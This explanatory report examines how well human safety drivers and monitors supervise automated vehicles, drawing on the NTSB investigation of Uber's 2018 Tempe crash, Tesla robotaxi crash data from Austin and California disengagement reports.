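A later MIT study used about 500,000 miles of data to model where drivers looked around the 290 times they switched Autopilot off, InsideEVs reports. According to The Independent, drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, and did not make up for this with longer looks ahead. They also checked their mirrors less often with Autopilot on. The researchers suggested that drivers may be bored, or may misunderstand what the system can do, a mistake that the system's good performance reinforces.

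These results are compatible. An owner may look around more on an easy stretch and still switch Autopilot off before a difficult junction. Most of the cases Fridman and colleagues recorded involved this kind of planning, and only about 390 involved a quick reaction to something already happening. Laboratory experiments, in which people miss many hazards and get worse over time, test reactions but not planning, because the experimenter decides when the car drives itself and what goes wrong.

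The MIT study is also consistent with the Gothenburg experiments, in which 28% of drivers hit an obstacle that the car ignored without warning. Suppose that the MIT drivers would also have missed 28% of such failures and that every miss would have caused a crash. The chance of getting through nine failures without a crash would be 0.72 to the power 9, or about 5%. Since there were no crashes, the drivers probably did not meet many more than nine such failures, but they could easily have met fewer. Nine in 112,500 miles is one every 12,500 miles, which is not rare for software that companies test with a safety driver. The MIT drivers may have met too few dangerous surprises to show how they would handle them.

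Observation on public roads cannot fill this gap, because a researcher who only watches has to wait for a dangerous failure. Surveys at least confirm that surprises occur. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that many regular users of three partial automation systems told IIHS they had had to take over suddenly. But people who failed to take over in time may not have survived to answer a survey, and those who never noticed a failure cannot report one.

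### Safety drivers on their own work

Private drivers can switch the automation on when they choose, but safety drivers have to supervise it for the whole shift. The two groups describe the work very differently.

Of the 26 Chinese safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed, 24 said supervising took much more attention than driving. Few said their attention flagged, even over long periods. One claimed to focus better as the hours went by, and another became more tense. The drivers did get tired, and one called the work very "brain-intensive".

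Two former Uber safety drivers, Ryan Kelley in Pittsburgh and an anonymous driver in Tempe, described work closer to Mackworth's clock. CityLab (2018) reports that they worked 8- to 10-hour shifts with one scheduled 30-minute break, often alone and often repeating the same loop. An hour or two could pass without a takeover. Kelley could feel his attention slipping hours into a night shift. The other driver described thinking it might be all right to look away because the car would react if anything happened.

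The working conditions probably explain much of the difference. The Chinese drivers worked in short stints on busy city streets, while Uber's drivers had long shifts on familiar routes. Uber's software had also been improving. In one week of March 2017, its cars had averaged only 0.67 miles between interventions on one loop in Tempe, so drivers had to intervene about every two minutes and had little time to get bored.

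Both sets of interviews may be unreliable, partly because even honest supervisors can report only the lapses they notice. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that their interviewees may not have wanted to admit neglecting their duty. Uber had dismissed both of its former drivers for safety violations, Kelley over a stop sign and the other for using a phone. Kelley disputed the dismissal, and both had reasons to blame the job.

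The job can also be frightening. Tesla had a team of test drivers, called Project Rodeo, that tested its software to the limit. In a Business Insider investigation that The Drive summarised, one of them described running on adrenaline for a whole eight-hour shift. Drivers on such a shift are unlikely to be bored, but it is hard to imagine anyone calmly judging for eight hours when to intervene to prevent a crash.

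Safety drivers also have to keep up with software changes. One of the Chinese drivers needed about a year to get to know the car, and said that predicting it was still getting easier. Every update could make some of this knowledge outdated. Engineers usually gave only a rough idea of what had changed, and did not know when the new version might fail. Once, an engineer working remotely said that a fault was fixed and asked the driver to test the car, which then nearly hit an obstacle. Drivers thought they learned the car's limits better from such incidents than from classroom training.

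Much of this work is invisible to outsiders. Some drivers helped engineers find and fix faults, and learned the commands on the job. Others reported the same fault at the same junction several times and heard nothing back. Cautious cars stop often, so drivers had to watch for vehicles that might hit them from behind. TaskUs, an outsourcing company, describes its own study of field operators, who also give roadside support and assist passengers. The study's list of duties is useful, but the study is weak evidence of how well operators cope, because TaskUs is a vendor in this business and presents the study with a framework for improving operators' wellbeing and performance.

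### Pressure and blame

Chinese law held the safety driver responsible for traffic violations even when the software caused them. One driver said that the company paid some compensation for a citation but could not restore the points lost on the driver's licence. Eight of the 26 said that an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal, and two-thirds considered their company's way of assigning responsibility unfair. A driver who took over just before a crash might be blamed for causing it, even though the job required drivers to intervene.

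Of the 26 professional drivers, 21 said they preferred to take control in a dangerous situation even if the car's decision might be right. They may therefore be less inclined to wait than the Gothenburg drivers who crashed, most of whom had waited for the car to act. Fear of blame would also discourage waiting. But the drivers were only saying what they would do, and one admitted to occasionally letting the car behave strangely on an empty road out of curiosity.

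Pressure can also come from managers. Kelley felt that some at Uber wanted drivers to accumulate miles and skip breaks, though Uber said drivers could rest for 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed to. Javier Medrano, the dismissed Tesla manager in Houston who alleges that the company wants late interventions, also describes exhaustion among managers. SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* reports his claim that he was responsible for 38 cars running around the clock, when Tesla's own limit was 15 operators per manager. Medrano says this meant working up to 80 hours a week, and that after one collision he could not remember the operator's call because he had taken it in his sleep. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but they point to a risk from tired managers that studies of the person at the wheel would miss.

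In 2018, most American companies testing self-driving cars had two people aboard, one ready to take the wheel and the other watching the computer, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Crash Highlights the Odd Job of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Driver* (2018). Uber had done the same, but in late 2017 it began sending many of its drivers out alone. It said that the second person had only taken notes, which it could now do from the car's records. Both former drivers valued having a colleague with them, and Kelley said that the colleague had also watched the pavements for people about to step out, so Uber may have unknowingly removed a safeguard.

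### Asleep or on the phone

The clearest evidence of failed supervision is film of drivers asleep at the wheel. In September 2026, a US congressman asked the road safety agency NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring system works, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). In November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described dozens of cases in the United States and Canada, some of which may be among the 43.

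These were private drivers. Cases among professionals are harder to find, apart from the Tesla safety driver whose passenger filmed him dozing, but outsiders also have fewer chances to film professionals. The videos can't be used to estimate how often people fall asleep, because most naps go unfilmed and nobody counts the drivers who stay awake. They do show that a car can drive for some time with its supervisor asleep and nothing going wrong. The record of such a trip would look as uneventful as one with an attentive supervisor.

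To find out whether drivers used phones at the wheel, Uber checked samples of video from inside its cars and relied on drivers to report themselves and one another. By March 2018, when it employed about 400 drivers, it had dismissed roughly a dozen for using phones. More had probably broken the rule, because spot checks miss most of what happens. One of those dismissed was the anonymous driver from Tempe, who called the ban on phones one of Uber's biggest rules and had covered 30,000 to 40,000 miles in its self-driving cars without an accident.

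## Accident investigation: the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

Rafaela Vasquez had been a safety driver for Uber in Tempe since June 2017, and the company's spot checks had never singled her out. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was alone in a Volvo that was driving itself round a test route while a television programme streamed on her phone. At 9.58 pm the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

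The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had the car's sensor log and video of Vasquez at the wheel. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses them to reconstruct the crash to within fractions of a second.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres a second, in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing the road on foot from the left, away from any crosswalk. The table shows what the software and Vasquez each did.

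| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead; software classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown object, assumed stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
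| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the driver takes over, at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

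Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors tracked Herzberg the whole time, but the software did not predict that she would cross the car's path until it was too late. It based its predictions on an object's class and past positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it kept losing the few seconds of data that would have shown Herzberg walking steadily across the road.

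Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it continuously classed the person as a pedestrian. It never did so with Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train its drivers for them. Herzberg's crossing was therefore a kind of hazard that the drivers knew and had trained for, but that the software was not fully equipped to handle.

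When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's settings kept it from braking hard. They limited braking force to about three-quarters of what the car could achieve and restricted how quickly that force could build up, so reaching the limit would have taken 1.4 seconds. When avoiding a crash required more than the permitted braking, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the safety driver could take over. It gave no alert when that second began. If permitted braking still could not prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without trying to soften the impact.

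Uber designed the system this way because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation. The report calls the safety driver the "primary countermeasure" in emergencies. In signal detection terms, Uber gave the software a strict criterion and relied on a person to catch its misses. But the driver had one second and no warning, and drivers in takeover experiments typically needed more time even when they were warned.

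### What the safety driver was doing

The car was moving for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes, she looked there 23 times. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident on the first lap of the route, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

Records from the streaming service show a programme playing on Vasquez's account from 9.16 to 9.59. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which drivers communicated with the system, but the tablet had recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. In court, her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on another phone on the passenger seat. NHPR reports both this account and the prosecution's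 claim that she was watching the programme. The difference matters for her guilt, but in both accounts she was not watching the road.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted Vasquez that it was handing back control. She took the wheel three seconds later, logged the event and switched the system back on. She could thus respond to a failure when the system alerted her, but it gave no alert of the one that killed Herzberg until the last fifth of a second before impact.

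Vasquez knew the rule against phones. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a magazine feature about the case, describes her driving out of Uber's garage that night past a poster that showed a driver staring at a phone and the words "It Can Wait".

### Whether a watching supervisor would have stopped in time

Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards a colleague who stood with a bicycle near the middle of the road, dressed in dark clothes like Herzberg's. The driver could see the colleague when the car was 194 metres from the crash site. In the car's video of the crash, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much better than the video suggests.

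When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still coming out of a long curve, and drivers in curves seldom look outside their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres away, just as Herzberg was entering the lane next to the car's. The NTSB calculated that a driver would have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection. It concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

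These limits look cautious. The investigators seem to have taken the time left before impact and subtracted the roughly two seconds the car needs to stop, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at full speed. At the braking force the police measured, the Volvo would have stopped in about 21 metres. That would give a driver about 2.7 seconds on the straight before having to brake, or slightly less if the brakes took time to reach full force.

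The driver might have avoided hitting Herzberg without stopping completely. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have responded to 20 variations of her walk across the road. The system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact, 2.5 seconds after the car reached the straight. In 17 variations, this slowed the car enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

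Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, argues in *Death By Uber 3* that even a safety driver watching the road would probably not have avoided the crash. He objects that the police judged Vasquez by the standards of people driving ordinary cars. He cites a simulator study by Merat and Jamson (2009) in which a vehicle came into view three seconds before it entered the participant's lane. People who were driving responded after about 0.9 seconds, and people supervising a highly automated car after about 2.4. He also cites a study by Fu, Johns and colleagues (2020) in which supervisors stayed alert while the automation missed some pedestrians. But when it failed once after a series of trials in which it had braked for every pedestrian, most of the cars hit the pedestrian.

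A delay of 2.4 seconds would have been too long by the NTSB's limit of 1.9 seconds, but just short enough by the other two calculations. An average supervisor might therefore have narrowly avoided Herzberg, and a slower one would not have. The dark would have made a quick response harder. The car had also begun to slow for a planned right turn, and lost nearly 3 mph in the second before the alert. A watching supervisor could have taken this as a sign that the car had detected Herzberg and waited for it to act, as the Gothenburg drivers did when they watched an obstacle approach.

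Still, Green concedes that the odds would have been better if Vasquez had been looking ahead. Even full braking just one second before the impact could have roughly halved the speed at which the car hit Herzberg, and pedestrians survive slower impacts far more often. The NTSB's conclusion is therefore sound if "avoid the crash or mitigate the impact" is taken as a whole, but it is less certain that an attentive safety driver would have prevented the collision.

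### How the safety driver became the main defence

Vasquez was the main defence in an emergency because Uber had removed or weakened others, each time for a practical reason. Volvo's emergency braking used the same radio frequencies as Uber's radars, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. Uber therefore set Volvo's system to switch off whenever its own software was driving. A simulation indicated that Volvo's system would also have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the impact, whereas Uber's alert came only 0.2 seconds before.

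In the autumn of 2017, Uber also stopped sending a second employee out with the driver, after the tablet made it simpler to record unusual events. Having one person do both jobs let Uber put more cars on the road. Vasquez had trained as the second person before Uber moved her to solo work in late October. The NTSB points out that a colleague in the car might have spotted the danger and would have reminded the driver of the job. Working alone also made supervision harder because the driver occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

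Managers rarely watched video from the cameras inside the cars. Uber could not document how often managers made spot checks, which usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its policy called for dismissal. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If she behaved on other shifts as she did on the night of the crash, a few minutes of video from any of them would have revealed the problem.

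Nobody at Uber's self-driving division had the sole job of assessing the risk of its road tests. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB concluded that this inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the company itself had become complacent, since it removed the second person from its test cars when things were going well.

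### Complacency as an explanation

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez, the safety driver, failed to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and failure to guard against automation complacency as contributing factors. The others were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

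Green, writing on the website Visual Expert, objects to this reasoning because the investigators described at length how badly people supervise automation and then still named the safety driver as the cause. The two findings are compatible, though, because a person's failure can be both predictable and the immediate cause of a crash. The NTSB does not assign blame or liability, so its finding of probable cause is not a verdict of guilt. But outsiders can easily mistake it for one because it lists the driver first and the company second.

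It is harder to establish that complacency led Vasquez to use her phone. Her experience fits that explanation, since she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Fatigue and boredom are weaker explanations. Investigators found no evidence that she was tired, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The programme was already playing when the car reached the public road, so the vigilance decrement, which develops during a watch, cannot explain why she started it. She may have learned over months that nothing happened when she looked away, but some people also use their phones in ordinary cars. Separating these explanations would require comparing her early shifts with her later ones, and the NTSB reports no such comparison.

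Investigating a single crash can show how a failure happened, including how the software processed the situation, and can expose weaknesses that an average would hide. The Tempe investigation found that Uber had cameras, training and a ban on phones, yet did not know that a driver was spending a third of a trip looking down. The crash also shows that a trained professional will not always be watching.

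The investigation cannot show how often safety drivers fail. Investigators examined this trip because someone died, and nobody examined the thousands of trips on which a safety driver took over in time or looked at a phone without crashing. At 11.2 miles per trip, 50,000 trips on this route total about 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is about 160 times the American average per mile. But a single death is statistically compatible with a true rate 40 times lower or five times higher, and counting only the route on which someone died inflates the figure.

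Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. In one, the safety driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. These records don't show how many dangerous failures the safety drivers caught.

### Uber's changes and the Board's recommendations

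Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, against 45 in Tempe. The company had by then changed both the software and the way it supervised the cars:

- The software kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks.
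- It no longer held back braking for a second, and it braked to soften a crash that it could not prevent. Uber also quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system had priority.
- Two people rode in each car again, and the one at the wheel no longer had to record events. That person could spend at most four hours a shift there, with a break after two.
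- A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a manager.

Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact, so the simulated car did not hit her. Such a simulation is a good test of whether engineers have fixed a known fault, but it provides little evidence about unknown ones. The NTSB cautiously praised Uber's changes, saying that the second person and the live monitoring began to address the failures of oversight. Uber made all the changes at once and drove much more slowly, so its later record could not have shown which change mattered most. It sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020.

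Most of the NTSB's six recommendations went to public authorities, because any other company could still test in Arizona as Uber had. Developers who had a person in the car did not need to apply to the state or submit a safety plan. The NTSB asked Arizona to require an application explaining how the company would deal with inattentive drivers, and to have experts review it. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same.

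The NTSB also asked the road safety agency NHTSA to require developers to submit safety assessments and to evaluate them, including how developers monitor their drivers. These assessments were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. The sixth recommendation was for Uber to finish setting up its safety management system. The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the crash did influence Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance, which asked for a second person in the front of the car, or extra training for a lone driver, at speeds above 25 mph.

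### Prosecution and blame

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea agreement left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour once she had completed probation, according to NHPR.

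The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. He said a crash was only a matter of time. Both accounts are consistent with the NTSB's findings, but Vasquez was the only defendant.

Research suggests that the public also tends to focus on the driver. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people recruited online one of five short stories each. In every story, a car had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and crashed when the driver failed to do so. The driver had been paying full attention, had chosen to use the car's entertainment system or had let their mind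 wander, and the distractions were either brief or longer.

Participants rated distracted drivers as less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but blamed them more than attentive drivers. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no detectable difference to the blame. On a scale from 0 to 100, the driver's estimated responsibility was about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's and about 65 points higher than the car's.

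Beckers and colleagues think this is unreasonable, because supervising automation itself reduces a person's ability to respond, and responsibility should be in proportion to that ability. One objection is that people who choose to give up their ability, as drunk drivers do, remain responsible for what follows. Many participants reasoned similarly, saying that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and then had not done it. This argument applies to someone who streams a programme at the wheel, but not to someone whose mind wanders after an hour of uneventful driving, and the participants blamed both about equally.

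The experiment only partly applies to the Tempe case. Its stories were about ordinary users, not employees whose company had banned phones and then failed to check that they complied. The drivers in the stories also received a request to take over, while Vasquez heard a sound when it was too late to act. About 80% of the participants had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car, and Beckers and colleagues did not tell them how hard supervision is. People who knew how hard it is might judge differently.

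## Fleet records: crashes and interventions with a safety monitor aboard

The Tempe investigation reconstructed a few seconds of one drive. The crash reports that companies file with the road safety agency NHTSA are only a few lines long, but they cover whole fleets over many months. The most useful case is Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, which began carrying passengers with a safety monitor aboard in June 2025. Tesla began to remove the monitors on 22 January 2026.

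### Where the monitor sat

For the first two months of Tesla's Robotaxi service, the safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat, ready to press a button that would stop the car, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*. Electrek considered this only slightly less safe than the driver's seat, because the cars kept to surface streets and lower speeds. A car that stops in its lane on a highway is a hazard. On 1 September 2025, Tesla extended the service to highways and moved the monitor to the driver's seat, with full controls.

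Texas law may also have influenced the move. On the same day, the state began requiring driverless systems to qualify as Level 4 or 5 and be able to reach a minimal risk condition. Electrek argues that putting a supervisor at the wheel made the service a Level 2 system again, which let Tesla keep operating without meeting that standard.

Monitors seem to have stayed in the passenger seat on ordinary streets, since Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* still describes them there after November 2025. The crash narratives mention only that a monitor was present. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* even describes a monitor behind the wheel in July 2025, before the move. It is therefore impossible to tell from the record whether monitors with a steering wheel did better than monitors with a button.

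### Seventeen crashes

Tesla at first withheld the narrative of every crash as confidential, which no other robotaxi company did. In May 2026 it released all 17 narratives, covering July 2025 to March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces their content. Every car had a monitor aboard. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the average speed as 5.9 mph. The table sorts the crashes by whether the monitor could plausibly have prevented them.

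| What happened | Crashes | Could the monitor have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the robotaxi while it stood still or crept forward | 7 | Hardly |
| The software hit a fixed object or a parked vehicle | 5 | Probably, by stopping the car in time |
| A remote driver hit a fixed object | 2 | Possibly, by stopping the car |
| A dog ran out, a car reversed the wrong way, or a tyre burst | 3 | Probably not, as the car was already reacting |

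The monitors' clearest misses are the five collisions with stationary objects. The cars drove into a chain across a parking lot entrance, clipped a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street, reversed into a pole, reversed against a kerb and scraped a parked tow truck. Four of these happened at 6 mph or less, when a car can stop within about a metre of braking, but noticing the danger was harder. A person in the front passenger seat cannot easily see a kerb beside a rear wheel, and the mirror that touched the tow truck was on the far side of the car. Robotaxis also pass close to things all day without touching them, so a monitor who stopped the car each time would raise many false alarms.

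In the two crashes with a remote driver, the monitor had asked for help, and the remote driver then hit a fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other, at 8 or 9 mph. The narratives include no attempt by the monitor to stop the car. Tesla crashes under a remote driver had reached five by autumn 2026, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

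Engineers can learn from a crash that a monitor fails to prevent, but this does not always prevent similar crashes. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Tesla in Dallas drove into a chain across a parking lot entrance, as the car in Austin had done eight months earlier. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because they ran into chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

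### What the crash rate measures

In autumn 2025, Tesla said that its robotaxis had covered 250,000 miles, and Electrek calculated that they had crashed once every 62,500 miles, which implies four crashes. Narratives released later show seven crashes before the end of September, or one every 36,000 miles. Early estimates of the crash rate can be far too low because reports arrive late.

By mid-January 2026, Electrek had counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It extrapolated the mileage from the roughly 700,000 "paid miles" that Tesla had reported up to November (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2026). At least nine of the 17 crashes happened with no passenger aboard, so if paid miles leave out driving without passengers, the true crash rate was lower.

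Shortly before Tesla removed the monitors, Electrek argued that if the cars crashed this often with a monitor trying to prevent it, they would crash even more without one. That is true only of crashes a monitor can prevent, and nobody outside Tesla knows how many the monitors did prevent, because the crash reports include only the failures that the monitors missed.

The five collisions with stationary objects amount to about one every 160,000 miles. Software that failed every 1,600 miles would produce that rate if the monitor missed 1% of the failures, and so would software that failed every 80,000 miles if the monitor missed half. Without a monitor, the first system would have such collisions 100 times as often, and the second only twice as often.

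The crash record after Tesla removed the monitors should help to tell these possibilities apart. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 crashes in the newest federal data, which run to September 2026. Of these, 19 happened with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The cars without monitors had covered nearly 2 million miles, so they crashed about once every 80,000 miles. The crash rate did not rise when Tesla removed the monitors.

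The monitors may still have helped, since with so few crashes the gap between one in 57,000 and one in 80,000 could be due to chance. Tesla had also been updating its software, and presumably removed the monitors first where it was most confident. Motorhead stresses that driverless crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September. But Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that Tesla put its driverless mileage at only 380,000 in July. If both mileage figures are right, miles grew faster than crashes.

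### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Jacobs compares Tesla's record with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. But robotaxi companies must report much smaller incidents than people usually take to the police. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, half of Tesla's 43 reported crashes happened at 1 mph or less.

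The reporting threshold also changed in June 2025. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a company no longer has to report that another vehicle hit its car if the damage is under $1,000 and nothing more serious happened. All of Tesla's robotaxi crashes fall under this looser rule, while most of Waymo's older ones fall under the earlier, stricter rule.

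The type of road matters too. None of Tesla's 43 crashes happened on a highway, and the highest speed was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Average figures for human drivers include highway driving, where people crash less often per mile.

Some of Tesla's faster crashes are in a separate federal dataset for Level 2 systems, so safety drivers' failures on highways may be missing from the robotaxi record. AutoGuide found four Cybercab crashes from September 2026 in the Level 2 data. The cars were test versions with a steering wheel and a driver, and one hit another car on a Philadelphia highway at 53 mph. Tesla has withheld the crash narratives.

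### Disengagement reports

Interventions that prevent crashes do not appear in crash reports. From 2014, California tried to capture them by requiring companies testing self-driving cars to report each disengagement, which it defined as switching off automated driving because the technology had failed or because safety required the driver to take over immediately (quoted in *Developing IncidentUI*, 2023).

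The reports covered only tests on Californian public roads with systems of Level 3 or above. They left out simulations, tests in other states and commercial services, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Most of Waymo's driving therefore never entered them. The last annual release covered more than 9 million miles up to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* extracted these figures for three companies:

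| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The department warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, so Zoox's threefold lead over Waymo does not show that its software was better. According to The Robot Report, each company decided what counted as a disengagement and chose where to test. A company that tries out its least proven software on its hardest streets will look worse than one that repeats an easy route.

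Disengagement counts also depend on the safety driver. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some drivers take over more readily than others, and that the count can fall because drivers have come to trust the car, even if the software has not changed. Many disengagements are precautions. A study described in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that test drivers started 80% of disengagements, because they felt uncomfortable or did not trust the car enough.

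Google's first report is more informative because the company checked what its safety drivers had prevented. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed it together with six other companies' reports. Between September 2014 and November 2015, Google's cars drove 424,331 miles and its safety drivers took over 69 times on their own initiative for safety reasons. Google simulated what would have happened without these takeovers, and the car crashed in 13 of the simulations. Other drivers were at fault in all the crashes that did happen.

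On these figures, the safety drivers met a dangerous failure about every 33,000 miles and caught all 13. That record implies, with 95% confidence, that their miss rate was below about 21%. Drivers who missed 28%, as the Gothenburg volunteers did, would have had just over a 1% chance of catching all 13. This is evidence that trained professionals do better than volunteers.

The sample is still small, and Google ran the simulations itself. A driver may also have more time to react when the car misreads a traffic light than when an obstacle appears three seconds ahead. In February 2016, shortly after the reporting period, a Google car wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way and sideswiped it, and the safety driver did not prevent the crash.

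### Reaction times

For several years, California also asked how long drivers took to resume control after the car alerted them to a failure. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave usable times in the first reports. Dixit and colleagues found averages of 0.83 seconds for Google and 0.84 for Mercedes-Benz, across 652 system failures. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that later studies found averages between 0.83 and 0.87 seconds, and that such times are available only in the reports from 2015 to 2017.

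These times are shorter than many in takeover experiments. But like those experiments, they are little help in judging how drivers respond to unannounced failures, because timing began only when the car raised the alarm. Mercedes-Benz's times had a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds, larger than their average, so some drivers must have taken far longer than others.

Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers reacted more slowly as a company accumulated test miles, and suggested that drivers had come to trust the cars. The correlations were weak (0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google), so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction time. The study had no record of individual drivers' experience, so its data could not show whether reactions slowed because drivers trusted the cars more, because the staff changed, or because the kinds of failure changed.

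They also used trust to explain why drivers took over more often in months when the software disengaged more often by itself. Drivers may lose trust after seeing failures, but bad software or a difficult test route would produce both kinds of disengagement without any change in trust.

### California's new rules

California approved new rules in April 2026 that abolish the disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report each month every time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. They no longer have to report precautionary takeovers. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report these malfunctions even if their simulations predict that the car would have been fine.

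Companies must also report miles driven, hard braking and cases where driverless cars get stuck. Hard braking means losing at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. These reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect.

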